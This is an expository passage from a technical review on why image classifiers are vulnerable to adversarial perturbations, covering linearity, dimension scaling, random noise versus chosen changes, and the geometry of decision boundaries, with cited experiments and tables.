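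Not all of these changes are tiny. On MNIST, 0.25 is 64 grey levels, which is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε was a fifth of a standard deviation and is not comparable with 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues also fooled GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with an imperceptible change of 0.007 to a photograph.

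Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that deep networks are too linear. They pointed out that engineers build them that way on purpose, because units such as ReLUs are easier to train when they behave almost linearly. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because a single step works whenever the loss is high enough at the end of it, which can happen with a curved function as well as a linear one.

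Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained the same small MNIST network with different amounts of weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and attacked each version with the fast gradient sign method. Under attack, the networks differed clearly in average confidence but not in accuracy, and their accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as ε grew. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity contributes to the high confidence of wrong answers, but that the accuracy curves alone could not show that it causes the errors.

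The distance formula suggests a simpler explanation for this result. Halving w and b in a linear classifier halves both the score gap and the dual norm, so confidence falls but the boundary does not move. Weight decay can also change the relative sizes of the weights, but to the extent that it only shrinks them all in proportion, it cannot test whether linearity brings the boundary close.

### Enlarged digits and half-black pictures

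Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the linear explanation. Their first objection was that the score grows with the number of pixels, just as the attacker's effect on it does. For example, if b is zero in the classifier with 3,072 weights, we can replace each value of the picture with four copies that have the same weight as the original. The attacker can then move the score four times as far, but the score has also risen from 10 to 40, so the distance is still 0.033.

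Tanay and Griffin checked this on the task of telling 3s from 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side by interpolation and added a little random noise to both versions. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at each size. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits required changes with an l2 norm of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, these norms are 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel. The large images had about fifty times as many dimensions, but the changes looked just as strong in them as in the small ones.

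They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 pictures of each class gave the noisy half weights near zero and the other half nearly equal weights, and it classified new pictures perfectly. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the black or white half mid-grey, an l-infinity change of 0.5. A person would also place such a picture halfway between the classes. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

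Tanay and Griffin also doubted that linear classifiers failed on MNIST for the same reason that deep networks failed on photographs. The changes to the digits were plainly visible and resembled the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas the changes that fooled GoogLeNet looked like fine-grained noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had looked at similar changes to digits and found no recognisable connection with 3s and 7s.

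The distance formula shows what sets the half-black task apart. Suppose that a uniformly mid-grey picture lies on the boundary, and measure every pixel from mid-grey, so that it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The highest possible score is then 0.5 × ‖w‖₁, for a picture in which every pixel is at its limit and pushes the score the same way. It follows that

l-infinity distance = 0.5 × (actual score / highest possible score).

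A half-black picture reaches nearly the highest possible score, so its distance is 0.5. For the classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.1, the highest possible score is 153.6. A picture that scores 10 reaches only 6.5% of that, so its distance is 0.033. The boundary is close when pictures match the weights poorly. In high dimensions, a picture can match poorly and still be classified correctly, because many weak contributions can add up to a correct answer. The linear argument doesn't predict how well pictures will match the weights after training. Tanay and Griffin's explanation was that training can tilt the boundary until it lies close to the data.

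### Do gradients grow with the size of the picture?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defended a corrected version of the linear argument. He initialisation, the standard way to set the random weights at the start of training, gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, which keeps signals from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the layers. For a single unit with d inputs, a typical starting weight is about 1/√d, so the magnitudes of its weights sum to about d × 1/√d = √d. If every input moves by 0.03 in the worst direction, the unit's output moves by about 1.7 with 3,072 inputs and by about 12 with 150,528. On standardised inputs, the output is typically around 1 in both cases.

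They proved that deep ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, follow the same rule at initialisation. For a fixed change per pixel, the effect of an attack grows as √d, rather than as d, the rate Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted. This holds in any norm. In the l2 norm, for instance, the length of the logits' gradients does not depend on d, but the length of a fixed change per pixel is proportional to √d.

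The randomness of the starting weights answers Tanay and Griffin's first objection. Their smaller size alone does not, because rescaling all the weights of a linear classifier leaves its boundary in place. Random weights do not match the picture, so the terms wᵢxᵢ partly cancel, and their sum grows only as √d times the typical weight. The attacker's terms all have the same sign, so their sum grows as d times the typical weight. The distance to the boundary therefore shrinks as 1/√d. In Tanay and Griffin's experiment, the weights learned from large digits looked like an enlarged copy of those learned from small ones, so the match was equally good at both sizes.

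Whether the √d rule matters in practice depends on how much of the initial randomness remains after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, then trained similar convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. Accuracy was the same at every size. Even after training, the l1 norm of the loss gradient on test pictures grew in proportion to √d, and networks trained on larger pictures were easier to attack.

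Enlarging pictures had therefore made convolutional networks more fragile but left a linear classifier unaffected. A plausible reason is that the copies of a pixel are always equal in the training data. Training doesn't show the network how to respond when they differ, so its random initial response to such differences can survive. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly suggested that networks revert to their initial gradients away from the training pictures, since on those pictures the gradients shrank and stopped depending on picture size. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks tend to be very confident on their training pictures, where cross-entropy is nearly flat anyway.

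The √d rule does not always hold for trained networks. Adversarial training weakened the dependence on size and, when strong enough, removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the dependence had nearly disappeared. The theory also predicts that average pooling, which replaces groups of neighbouring values with their mean, shrinks the gradients. Networks with average pooling were more robust, but less so than predicted, and their gradients were about ten times as large after training as at initialisation.

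Later mathematical results support the rule for random networks and extend it from a typical input to the worst one. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) determined the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, up to a constant factor, for very wide networks without bias terms. They scale the starting weights differently from the standard recipe, and Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, give the factor for converting between the two as 1/√d. After conversion, the steepest slope for l-infinity changes grows as √d, and depth adds only a factor that grows like the square root of the logarithm of the depth. The steepest slope in such networks is therefore hardly steeper than the slope at a typical input, whereas it grows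 exponentially in Soleymani and colleagues' specially constructed example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses gradient bounds to prove the claim in its title for random weights.

Copying pixels adds dimensions without adding detail, so it is an artificial test. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that a network had to sort by generator. At each size they measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this change fell about sixfold between 64 and 400 pixels on the food photographs and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated pictures.

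Under the √d rule, if the l2 distance to the boundary stays constant, the mean squared change is inversely proportional to the number of values, so here it should fall by a factor of 39. For the undefended networks on the food and synthetic pictures, the measured factors range from 6.5 to about 130. The change shrinks in every case, as predicted, but the rate varies so much that the rule can explain at most part of the decrease.

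These networks also did not start from random weights at each size. The convolutional ones had already been trained on ImageNet. A fourth model used the fixed image encoder of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, and resized every picture to 224 pixels a side before encoding it. The encoder's weights and input size were therefore the same throughout, yet the change needed to fool this model still fell by a factor of 6.5 on the food photographs and 26 on the synthetic pictures. Initial weights that depend on picture size cannot explain that fall. The finer detail in larger pictures might explain it, because that detail can carry weak cues that an attacker can alter with small changes. This would also fit the especially steep fall for most networks on the synthetic pictures, whose classes differ only subtly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is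 the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

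## Why does random noise of the same size rarely work?

Small changes with random signs mostly cancel in a weighted sum. A well-chosen change moves the input toward the decision boundary, while a random change of the same length moves it almost parallel to the boundary. In high dimension this is true of nearly every random direction, regardless of the boundary's orientation.

### Almost every direction leads sideways

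Suppose the coordinate axes are rotated so that the first axis points from a picture straight to the nearest point on the boundary. A random direction can be represented by an arrow of length 1 with n coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, and they all have the same average because every direction is equally likely, so each square averages 1/n. The first coordinate measures how far the arrow points towards the boundary, and its typical size is therefore 1/√n. In three dimensions this is 0.58, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees to the first axis. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, it is 0.018, an angle of 89 degrees.

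*Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* (Wegner, 2021) uses the same rotation and treats the fixed direction as a north pole, so the first coordinate is the height above the equator. Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so random directions are nearly perpendicular to the pole. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, by contrast, only 10% of the surface lies within a height of 0.1 of the equator.

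To see what changes in high dimension, cut a solid ball of radius 1 into slices parallel to the equator. The slice at height h is a ball with one dimension fewer and a radius of √(1 − h²). At a height of 0.1, this radius is only 0.5% smaller than at the equator. But the slice's volume depends on the radius raised to the power n − 1, and 0.995 to the power 3,071 is about 0.0000002. The slice at 0.1 is therefore about five million times smaller than the one at the equator. Wegner proves that the share of the ball farther than h from the equator is at most

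2/(h√(n − 1)) × e^(−h²(n − 1)/2).

For n = 3,072, this bound is 1.6% at h = 0.05 and less than one ten-millionth at h = 0.1. The bound is for the solid ball, but in this many dimensions nearly all of the ball's volume lies just under its surface. The inner ball with 99% of the radius holds less than a ten-trillionth of the volume.

The equator is one example of concentration of measure. On a high-dimensional sphere, a hemisphere extended slightly past the equator covers nearly the whole sphere. The same is true of any set that covers half the sphere, whatever its shape. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues express this with the concentration function α(ε), the largest share of a space that can lie farther than ε from a set holding at least half of it. On high-dimensional spheres and in many similar spaces, α(ε) falls exponentially as ε grows. Some researchers have used this to argue that nearby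 errors are unavoidable, but the equator example is enough to compare random changes with chosen ones.

### How far a random change has to go

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r. If a random unit vector has component v₁ toward the boundary, a step of length t along it brings the picture closer by t × v₁, so it reaches the boundary when t = r/v₁. Half of all random directions have a negative v₁ and lead away from the boundary. For the others, v₁ is typically about 1/√n, so the step must be about r√n long. That is 55 times the boundary distance for CIFAR-10 and 388 times for ImageNet. In the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.1, the boundary was 1.8 away in the l2 norm. A typical random direction that leads toward it would reach it after about 100, which is more than the distance of 55 between an all-black picture and an all-white one.

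Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to each of an input's n coordinates. The length of the noise vector is close to σ√n and varies little. For each of several values of n, Wegner drew 100 such vectors with σ = 1. Their average length was 10.10 with 100 coordinates and 1,000.03 with a million, and the variance of the length stayed near 0.5 throughout. But the component of the noise along any fixed direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however large n is. So adding dimensions makes the noise longer without making it more likely to cross a given flat boundary.

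This explains much of what puzzled Szegedy and colleagues. Their adversarial changes averaged 0.058 per pixel, an l2 length of 0.058 × √784 = 1.6. Noise of 0.1 per pixel is longer, but it typically moves a digit only about 0.1 towards the boundary, so crossing the boundary would take a push sixteen times the typical size. With noise of 1 per pixel, a flat boundary at a distance of 1.6 would produce errors on about 5% of noisy digits, but the network got about half of them wrong. Boundaries with other classes probably explain some of the difference, and curvature may explain more.

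### Searching within a few random directions

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived the gap between random and worst-case changes for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) then studied an intermediate case, in which the attacker can combine m random directions in any proportions and looks for the shortest combination that changes the classifier's answer. This is random noise of adjustable length when m is 1, and an unrestricted attack when m equals n.

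For a flat boundary, they proved that the shortest successful change has a length of about

r × √(n/m).

The argument for a single random direction extends to m random directions. The unit vector pointing straight at the boundary has n coordinates whose squares average 1/n, so the part of it that lies in the space spanned by m random directions has a squared length of about m/n. Within that space, the score gap therefore falls at most √(m/n) times as fast as it does along the best direction, and the attacker has to go √(n/m) times as far. For m of at least 250, the plotted bounds are within about 14% of the formula. The bounds for a single direction are much wider because one random direction can be almost parallel to the boundary.

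Because of the square root, an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times the boundary distance, which may still be too small to notice in a photograph.

Real boundaries bend, so Fawzi and colleagues added a condition on curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it, and they use the smaller of the two sides' balls. Let q be the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has an infinite q. The condition is

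r/q ≤ 0.2 × m/n,

with a correction that is close to 1 when m is large. If m is 1% of n, then q must be at least 500 times r. When the condition holds, the necessary length is, apart from similar corrections, between 0.875 and 1.45 times r√(n/m), with high probability.

This condition is strict because the sideways distance is so long. A surface with radius q departs from its tangent plane by about s²/(2q) after a sideways distance of s. Here s is about r√(n/m), so even with the smallest q that the condition allows, the boundary bends away from its tangent plane by only about r/10, a tenth of its original distance.

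Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on two small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two large ones for ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images per network, they picked m random directions, searched for the shortest successful change within their span, and divided its length by the length the formula predicts from the unrestricted attack. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network and every m from a quarter of n down to a hundredth. Individual ratios varied more when m was small, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34. Because q is hard to measure in high dimension, they examined two-dimensional slices of the input space. The boundaries in these slices looked nearly flat except where several classes met.

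In a last demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues used directions that were not random. They allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed in various positions and sizes. The resulting text was too faint to see in the photograph, but it made a network classify the picture as a pineapple.

### Classifiers that pass random tests

A tester who adds noise to a picture and sees no errors may conclude that the classifier is stable there. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how misleading such a test can be. If a flat boundary lies at distance r and the tester draws points uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the picture, the chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

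½ × (1 − r²/δ²)^(n/2).

They also tested networks that each separated two classes of CIFAR-10. They first looked for the smallest successful change along the gradient, then tried 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius was 2, 5 or 10 times the length of that change. The table compares the results with the formula, taking r to be the length of the successful gradient change.

| Radius of the ball | Highest chance that any of 2,000 changes crosses a flat boundary | Share of attackable test images that at least one change fooled |
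|---|---|---|
| 2 times the attack | below 10⁻¹⁸⁸ | 0.17% |
| 5 times the attack | below 10⁻²⁴ | 2.57% |
| 10 times the attack | 0.02% | 40.57% |

Random changes were far weaker than chosen ones, but they succeeded much more often than the formula allows. The attack probably overestimated r, because it followed only the gradient at the original picture. If the true distance to the boundary were 63% of the attack's length, a flat boundary alone would give about 40% in the last row. Curvature could also contribute.

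Sutton and colleagues built a model in which a classifier is accurate and appears stable under random noise, yet is vulnerable to adversarial changes. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the two centres are only 0.1 apart, and the classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between them. In two or three dimensions the balls overlap almost entirely and the classifier is little better than guessing. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all of each ball's volume lies close to the slice through its centre parallel to the boundary, and so about 0.05 from the boundary on the correct side. If the points are spread evenly through the balls, the paper's bounds put the error rate below two in a million, and all but two in a million points have an adversarial change of length 0.1 or less. A random change drawn from a ball of radius 0.1 causes an error at most about three times in 100,000.

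Random tests miss the weakness because typical points lie 0.05 from the plane. Sutton and colleagues also studied two half-balls whose flat faces touch. There, typical points lie about 1/√n from the boundary, and a random change of fixed length moves them towards it by a similar amount. The chance of an error therefore does not vanish as n grows, and random tests easily reveal the weakness.

They conclude that testers need exponentially many random samples to find a nearby error. This is true if the noise length stays at a fixed multiple, greater than 1, of the boundary distance as n grows. If the length instead grows as r√n, the chance that a sample causes an error does not shrink with n.

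### What errors in noise reveal

Ford and colleagues used this longer noise to work out how close the nearest error should be. In their half-space model the boundary is a plane, and the error set is everything on its far side. Noise moves the image towards the plane by a normal random amount with standard deviation σ, and an error occurs when that amount exceeds the distance r. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The error rate is then μ = Φ(−r/σ), and solving for the distance gives

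r = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes the result positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of an input wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the input. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the error. In CIFAR-10, which has 3072 dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 away, 24 times as far as the error.

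Even a very low error rate under Gaussian noise implies a close boundary. If the noise has standard deviation σ, one error in a thousand puts the boundary 3.1σ from the input, and one in a billion puts it 6σ away. At σ = 0.1, a classifier would have to make fewer than three errors in ten million to keep the boundary more than 0.5 away, the usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10.

Ford and colleagues compared real networks with the model. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that gave an error rate of 1%, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They did this for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most results were close to the model's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther from the images than predicted.

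Single images can deviate more from the model's predictions. For one CIFAR-10 picture and noise of 0.04, the model predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159. (The paper gives an error rate of 0.21% for this picture, which implies 0.114 by its formula. A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so one of the figures is probably wrong.) For an ImageNet picture of a panda, the model predicted that the class "miniature poodle" would begin at 0.246, and the attack reached it at 0.189. An attack that could target any class found an error at 0.024, so the errors found by noise need not belong to the nearest wrong class.

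Another CIFAR-10 example shows how noise errors and adversarial examples are related. With noise of 0.05 and an error rate of about 1.7%, the formula gives a distance of 0.106, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Each noisy copy was about 2.8 from the original. When Ford and colleagues averaged many of the misclassified copies, the network still misclassified the result, which was only 0.33 from the original. Averaging cancels the sideways parts of the noise, which differ from copy to copy, and keeps the copies' shared push towards the boundary.

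### What holds for any boundary

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not assume a flat boundary, but it applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image. If a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies falls in the error set, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before, whatever the shape of the set.

Among error sets that contain the same share μ of an input's noisy copies, a half-space grows the slowest when the set is extended by a distance ε in every direction. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the extended set contains at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ) of the copies, with equality for a half-space, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This share reaches one half by the time ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of all noisy copies therefore lie within about 0.23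 of an error, however irregular the boundary is.

Errors can lie close to most noisy copies of an image without lying close to the clean image. Suppose the error set is every point more than 5.7 from a CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are errors and the median copy is about 0.16 from one, but the clean image has no error within 5.7. The inequality allows this, so we know that errors lie close to clean images only from the measurements, which show that real boundaries are much more like planes than like this sphere.

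Ford and colleagues also estimated the median distance from noisy copies of test images to the nearest error, using 1,000 copies per image. For all five networks, this distance was close to the maximum the inequality allows. Errors could therefore be much farther from noisy images only if the networks made fewer errors in noise, which is mainly what adversarial training achieved on CIFAR-10.

An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception. It resisted small l-infinity changes, but with noise of σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to threshold the pixels, treating each as either ink or background. Small changes then have no effect, but strong noise can push many pixels across the threshold. This result is consistent with the inequality, which concerns l2 distances from noisy images.

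For most of the networks, the errors in noise are enough to predict errors close to clean images, without the densely scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed. But the half-space formula works in both directions, so a close boundary also implies errors in noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) objects that this work does not explain where the errors in noise come from.

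Lack of training on noise is not a sufficient explanation. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test pictures. Noise training did make their networks moderately more robust to attacks, but Sutton and colleagues found no significant benefit and a large loss of accuracy. This disagreement may come partly from how Sutton and colleagues measured vulnerability. They counted an image as vulnerable if a change of any length up to 5 succeeded, which is ten times the usual l2 budget, so a boundary that had moved from a distance of 0.5 to 1 would not have affected their count.

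## What does the boundary around a real image look like?

A network's errors on noisy images indicate roughly how far away the nearest error is, but not how wide the error region is or whether the boundary bends. To find out, researchers have traced the boundary itself, starting from real images.

### Stepping to the nearest boundary

Dividing the score gap by the length of its gradient gives a first estimate of the distance to the boundary, but this is inaccurate if the gradient changes along the way. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore updates the estimate step by step. It treats the network as linear around the current point, estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class, and steps straight to the nearest boundary. It repeats this from each new point until the predicted class changes, then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure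 that the result is across the boundary.

In the earlier example, the gap started at 2 and fell at a rate of 10 per unit of distance, which dropped to 5 after a distance of 0.1. DeepFool's first step ends at 0.2, where the gap is still 0.5, and a second step of 0.1 reaches the boundary at 0.3. If the rate instead rises to 20 after 0.1, the boundary is at 0.15, so the first step overshoots it and the algorithm stops at 0.2, a third farther than the boundary.

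The table gives the average l2 length of the change divided by the l2 length of the image. For the fast gradient sign method, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest single ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images, which puts that method at some disadvantage.

| Network | Data | Test error | DeepFool | Szegedy and colleagues' method | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
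| LeNet | MNIST | 1% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | not run | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | not run | 0.047 |

For GoogLeNet, a change about 1/500 as long as the image was enough to change the predicted class. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps, but it takes the step that looks best at the time and isn't guaranteed to find the shortest change. Its distances are therefore upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, like those of any attack. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) identifies one reason DeepFool can miss the shortest change. The line from an image to the nearest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle, but DeepFool's line may not. The paper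 adds a step that turns the change towards the right angle.

### What a slice shows and hides

The usual way to draw a decision boundary is to choose an image and two directions, then colour each point of the plane they define by the class the network predicts there. This slice preserves the distances between its points, whereas a projection of all the dimensions onto a page can put distant points on top of each other.

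A two-dimensional slice through the input space around a CIFAR-10 image covers only two of 3,072 dimensions, so what it shows depends on which two directions are chosen. If both are random and the boundary is flat, the nearest boundary in the slice is about √(3,072/2) ≈ 39 times as far away as the nearest boundary overall. The same boundary can also look flat in one slice and sharply curved in another.

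A slice can also make a single region look like several. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) show a slice where the straight line between two images with the same label crosses four other regions. They then searched for paths that keep the same label all the way. When a straight line left the class, they moved its midpoint by the smallest change that restored the label, and repeated this on the two halves. They tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds on CaffeNet: two ordinary images, an ordinary image and an adversarial one, and an ordinary image and altered static. The network gave both images in each pair the same label. They found a path every time, although they checked only sample points along each path and could have missed a narrow gap. Still, an image that the network wrongly labels "puma" seems to lie in the same region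 as images of real pumas.

### How many directions lead to an error?

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r from an image, and an attacker can move the image a distance ε. Moving it that far along a unit vector reaches the boundary if the vector's component straight toward the boundary is at least r/ε. For any set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors, the squares of these components add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/r)² of the vectors can reach the boundary. If ε is three times r, up to nine can.

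In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that this number can be reached, apart from rounding, and used the gradient to build such sets of directions. On a fully connected MNIST network, with changes of l2 length 5, they found an average of 44 successful directions per digit. About 25 of these also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions, at the same length, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For convolutional networks they found only 15 directions, two of which transferred, but mixtures still fooled the first network 80% of the time and the second 63%.

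These counts depend heavily on the budget. A length of 5 is 0.18 per pixel, about three times the average change that Szegedy and colleagues needed on MNIST. At half that length, the formula gives only a quarter as many directions. Paiton and colleagues also object that Tramèr and colleagues clipped pixel values to the valid range after constructing their directions, which changes the angles between them. In a check on 100 digits, no pair was still exactly perpendicular. The directions may well still be independent, but the clipping makes their number less certain.

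Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the boundaries of two MNIST networks. Along the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digit, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first network's. This supports the earlier explanation of why enlarging Szegedy and colleagues' changes made them fool a second network far more often.

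*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) tested whether a small set of directions matters more than others, using a subspace derived from the network's structure at each input. Removing the part of each adversarial change that lay in this subspace cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the part that lay in a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%.

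### One change that works on most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single changes that each alter a network's answer on most images, which suggests that the boundaries near different images have something in common. Their algorithm starts with no change and goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current change fails on an image, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that makes it succeed, adds that to the current change, and shrinks the result back into the epsilon-ball if necessary.

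The resulting changes, computed from 10,000 training images and limited to ten grey levels per value, altered between 77.8% and 93.7% of the answers of six ImageNet networks on 50,000 new images. For GoogLeNet, a change computed from 500 training images, fewer than one per class, altered more than 30% of the answers. A change computed for VGG-19 altered at least 53% of the answers of each of the other networks.

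Universal changes are much longer than changes tailored to one image. A universal change of ten grey levels is two and a half times the usual ImageNet budget. In the l2 norm, with pixels from 0 to 255, a universal change of length 2,000 altered 85% of CaffeNet's answers, while random noise of that length altered 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the boundary distance by √n to estimate that most images need random noise of length about 20,000 before the answer changes. This implies a boundary distance of about 50, so the universal change is about a tenth as long as the noise and about forty times as long as a tailored change.

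The directions that point straight at the boundary from different images lay mostly in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input. A random change of length 2,000 drawn from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind altered nearly 38% of the answers, so these shared directions explain part of the effect.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, argued that shared curvature explains much of the rest. A step parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it. But if the boundary wraps around the image like part of a sphere whose radius is ten times the boundary distance r, a sideways step reaches it after √(2 × 10 − 1) × r, or about 4.4r. A direction in which the boundary wraps around many images is therefore a good universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a version of this for any network whose boundary is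 curved enough in a shared subspace.

To test the idea, the researchers averaged the curvature near 100 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the directions in which a LeNet's boundary curved most tightly around them. Random mixtures of these directions changed nearly 85% of the network's answers on new images, though they were only a fifth as long as the noise needed to fool it on most images. Mixtures drawn from subspaces built only from the directions pointing straight at the boundary changed fewer answers. The boundary was strongly curved in slices along a universal change but nearly flat in slices along random directions.

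The experiment shows that shared curved directions are effective, but it does not separate the effect of curvature from that of the slope of the scores. Fawzi and colleagues found that 200 shared curved directions captured 64% of the length of a LeNet's smallest adversarial changes. They captured 25% of the length of random changes, as expected for 200 of 3,072 dimensions. So the score gap also tends to fall quickly in the curved directions. In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) object that the curvature conditions are hard to verify because they refer to the exact nearest boundary point of every image. Without assuming that the boundary curves around the images, they prove that a subspace contains short successful changes for many images if it captures enough of the gradient for most of them, the gradient changes slowly, and the estimated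 boundary distances are short.

It is also unclear how far universality extends to other network designs. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats it as a fundamental property of adversarial examples, because later work extended universal changes to object detection and image segmentation. But *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several studies in which universal changes designed for convolutional networks had limitations when applied to vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

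### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues made the most detailed measurements so far around individual images. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, they searched for the shortest change that made the network misclassify the image. They then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they had up to 50 per image. Every changed image had to have valid pixel values, so that clipping would not alter the angles between changes. They did this for a ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in an ordinary version and a version trained on worst-case changes of l2 length up to 0.5.

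The table shows how many of the 100 images had the ResNet-50's answer change within a given l2 length, along the first and the tenth direction. The counts are calculated from accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report.

| l2 length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
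| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, all ten directions led to an error within the usual l2 budget of 0.5 for every image. The distance to an error kept growing up to the 50th direction, but more and more slowly, and even in the 50th direction the changes were hardly visible.

If the boundary were a single flat surface, the search would find only one adversarial direction. That direction would meet the boundary at a right angle, so every direction perpendicular to it would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. With ten classes, each image has nine score gaps, one between its own class and each of the others. If all nine were linear, the search could find at most nine perpendicular directions. It found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image, so the score gaps must be nonlinear.

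Even if the boundary is close along each of 50 axes, it could be far away in the directions between them. To test this, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the space spanned by the axes and searched along each for the point where the network's classification changed. As they added axes, the average distance to the boundary and its spread both rose smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few dimensions. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between the axes than along them.

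The averages include only boundary points inside the valid pixel range, a restriction that could exclude up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network. The boundary is probably farther away in those directions, so the averages may underestimate its distance.

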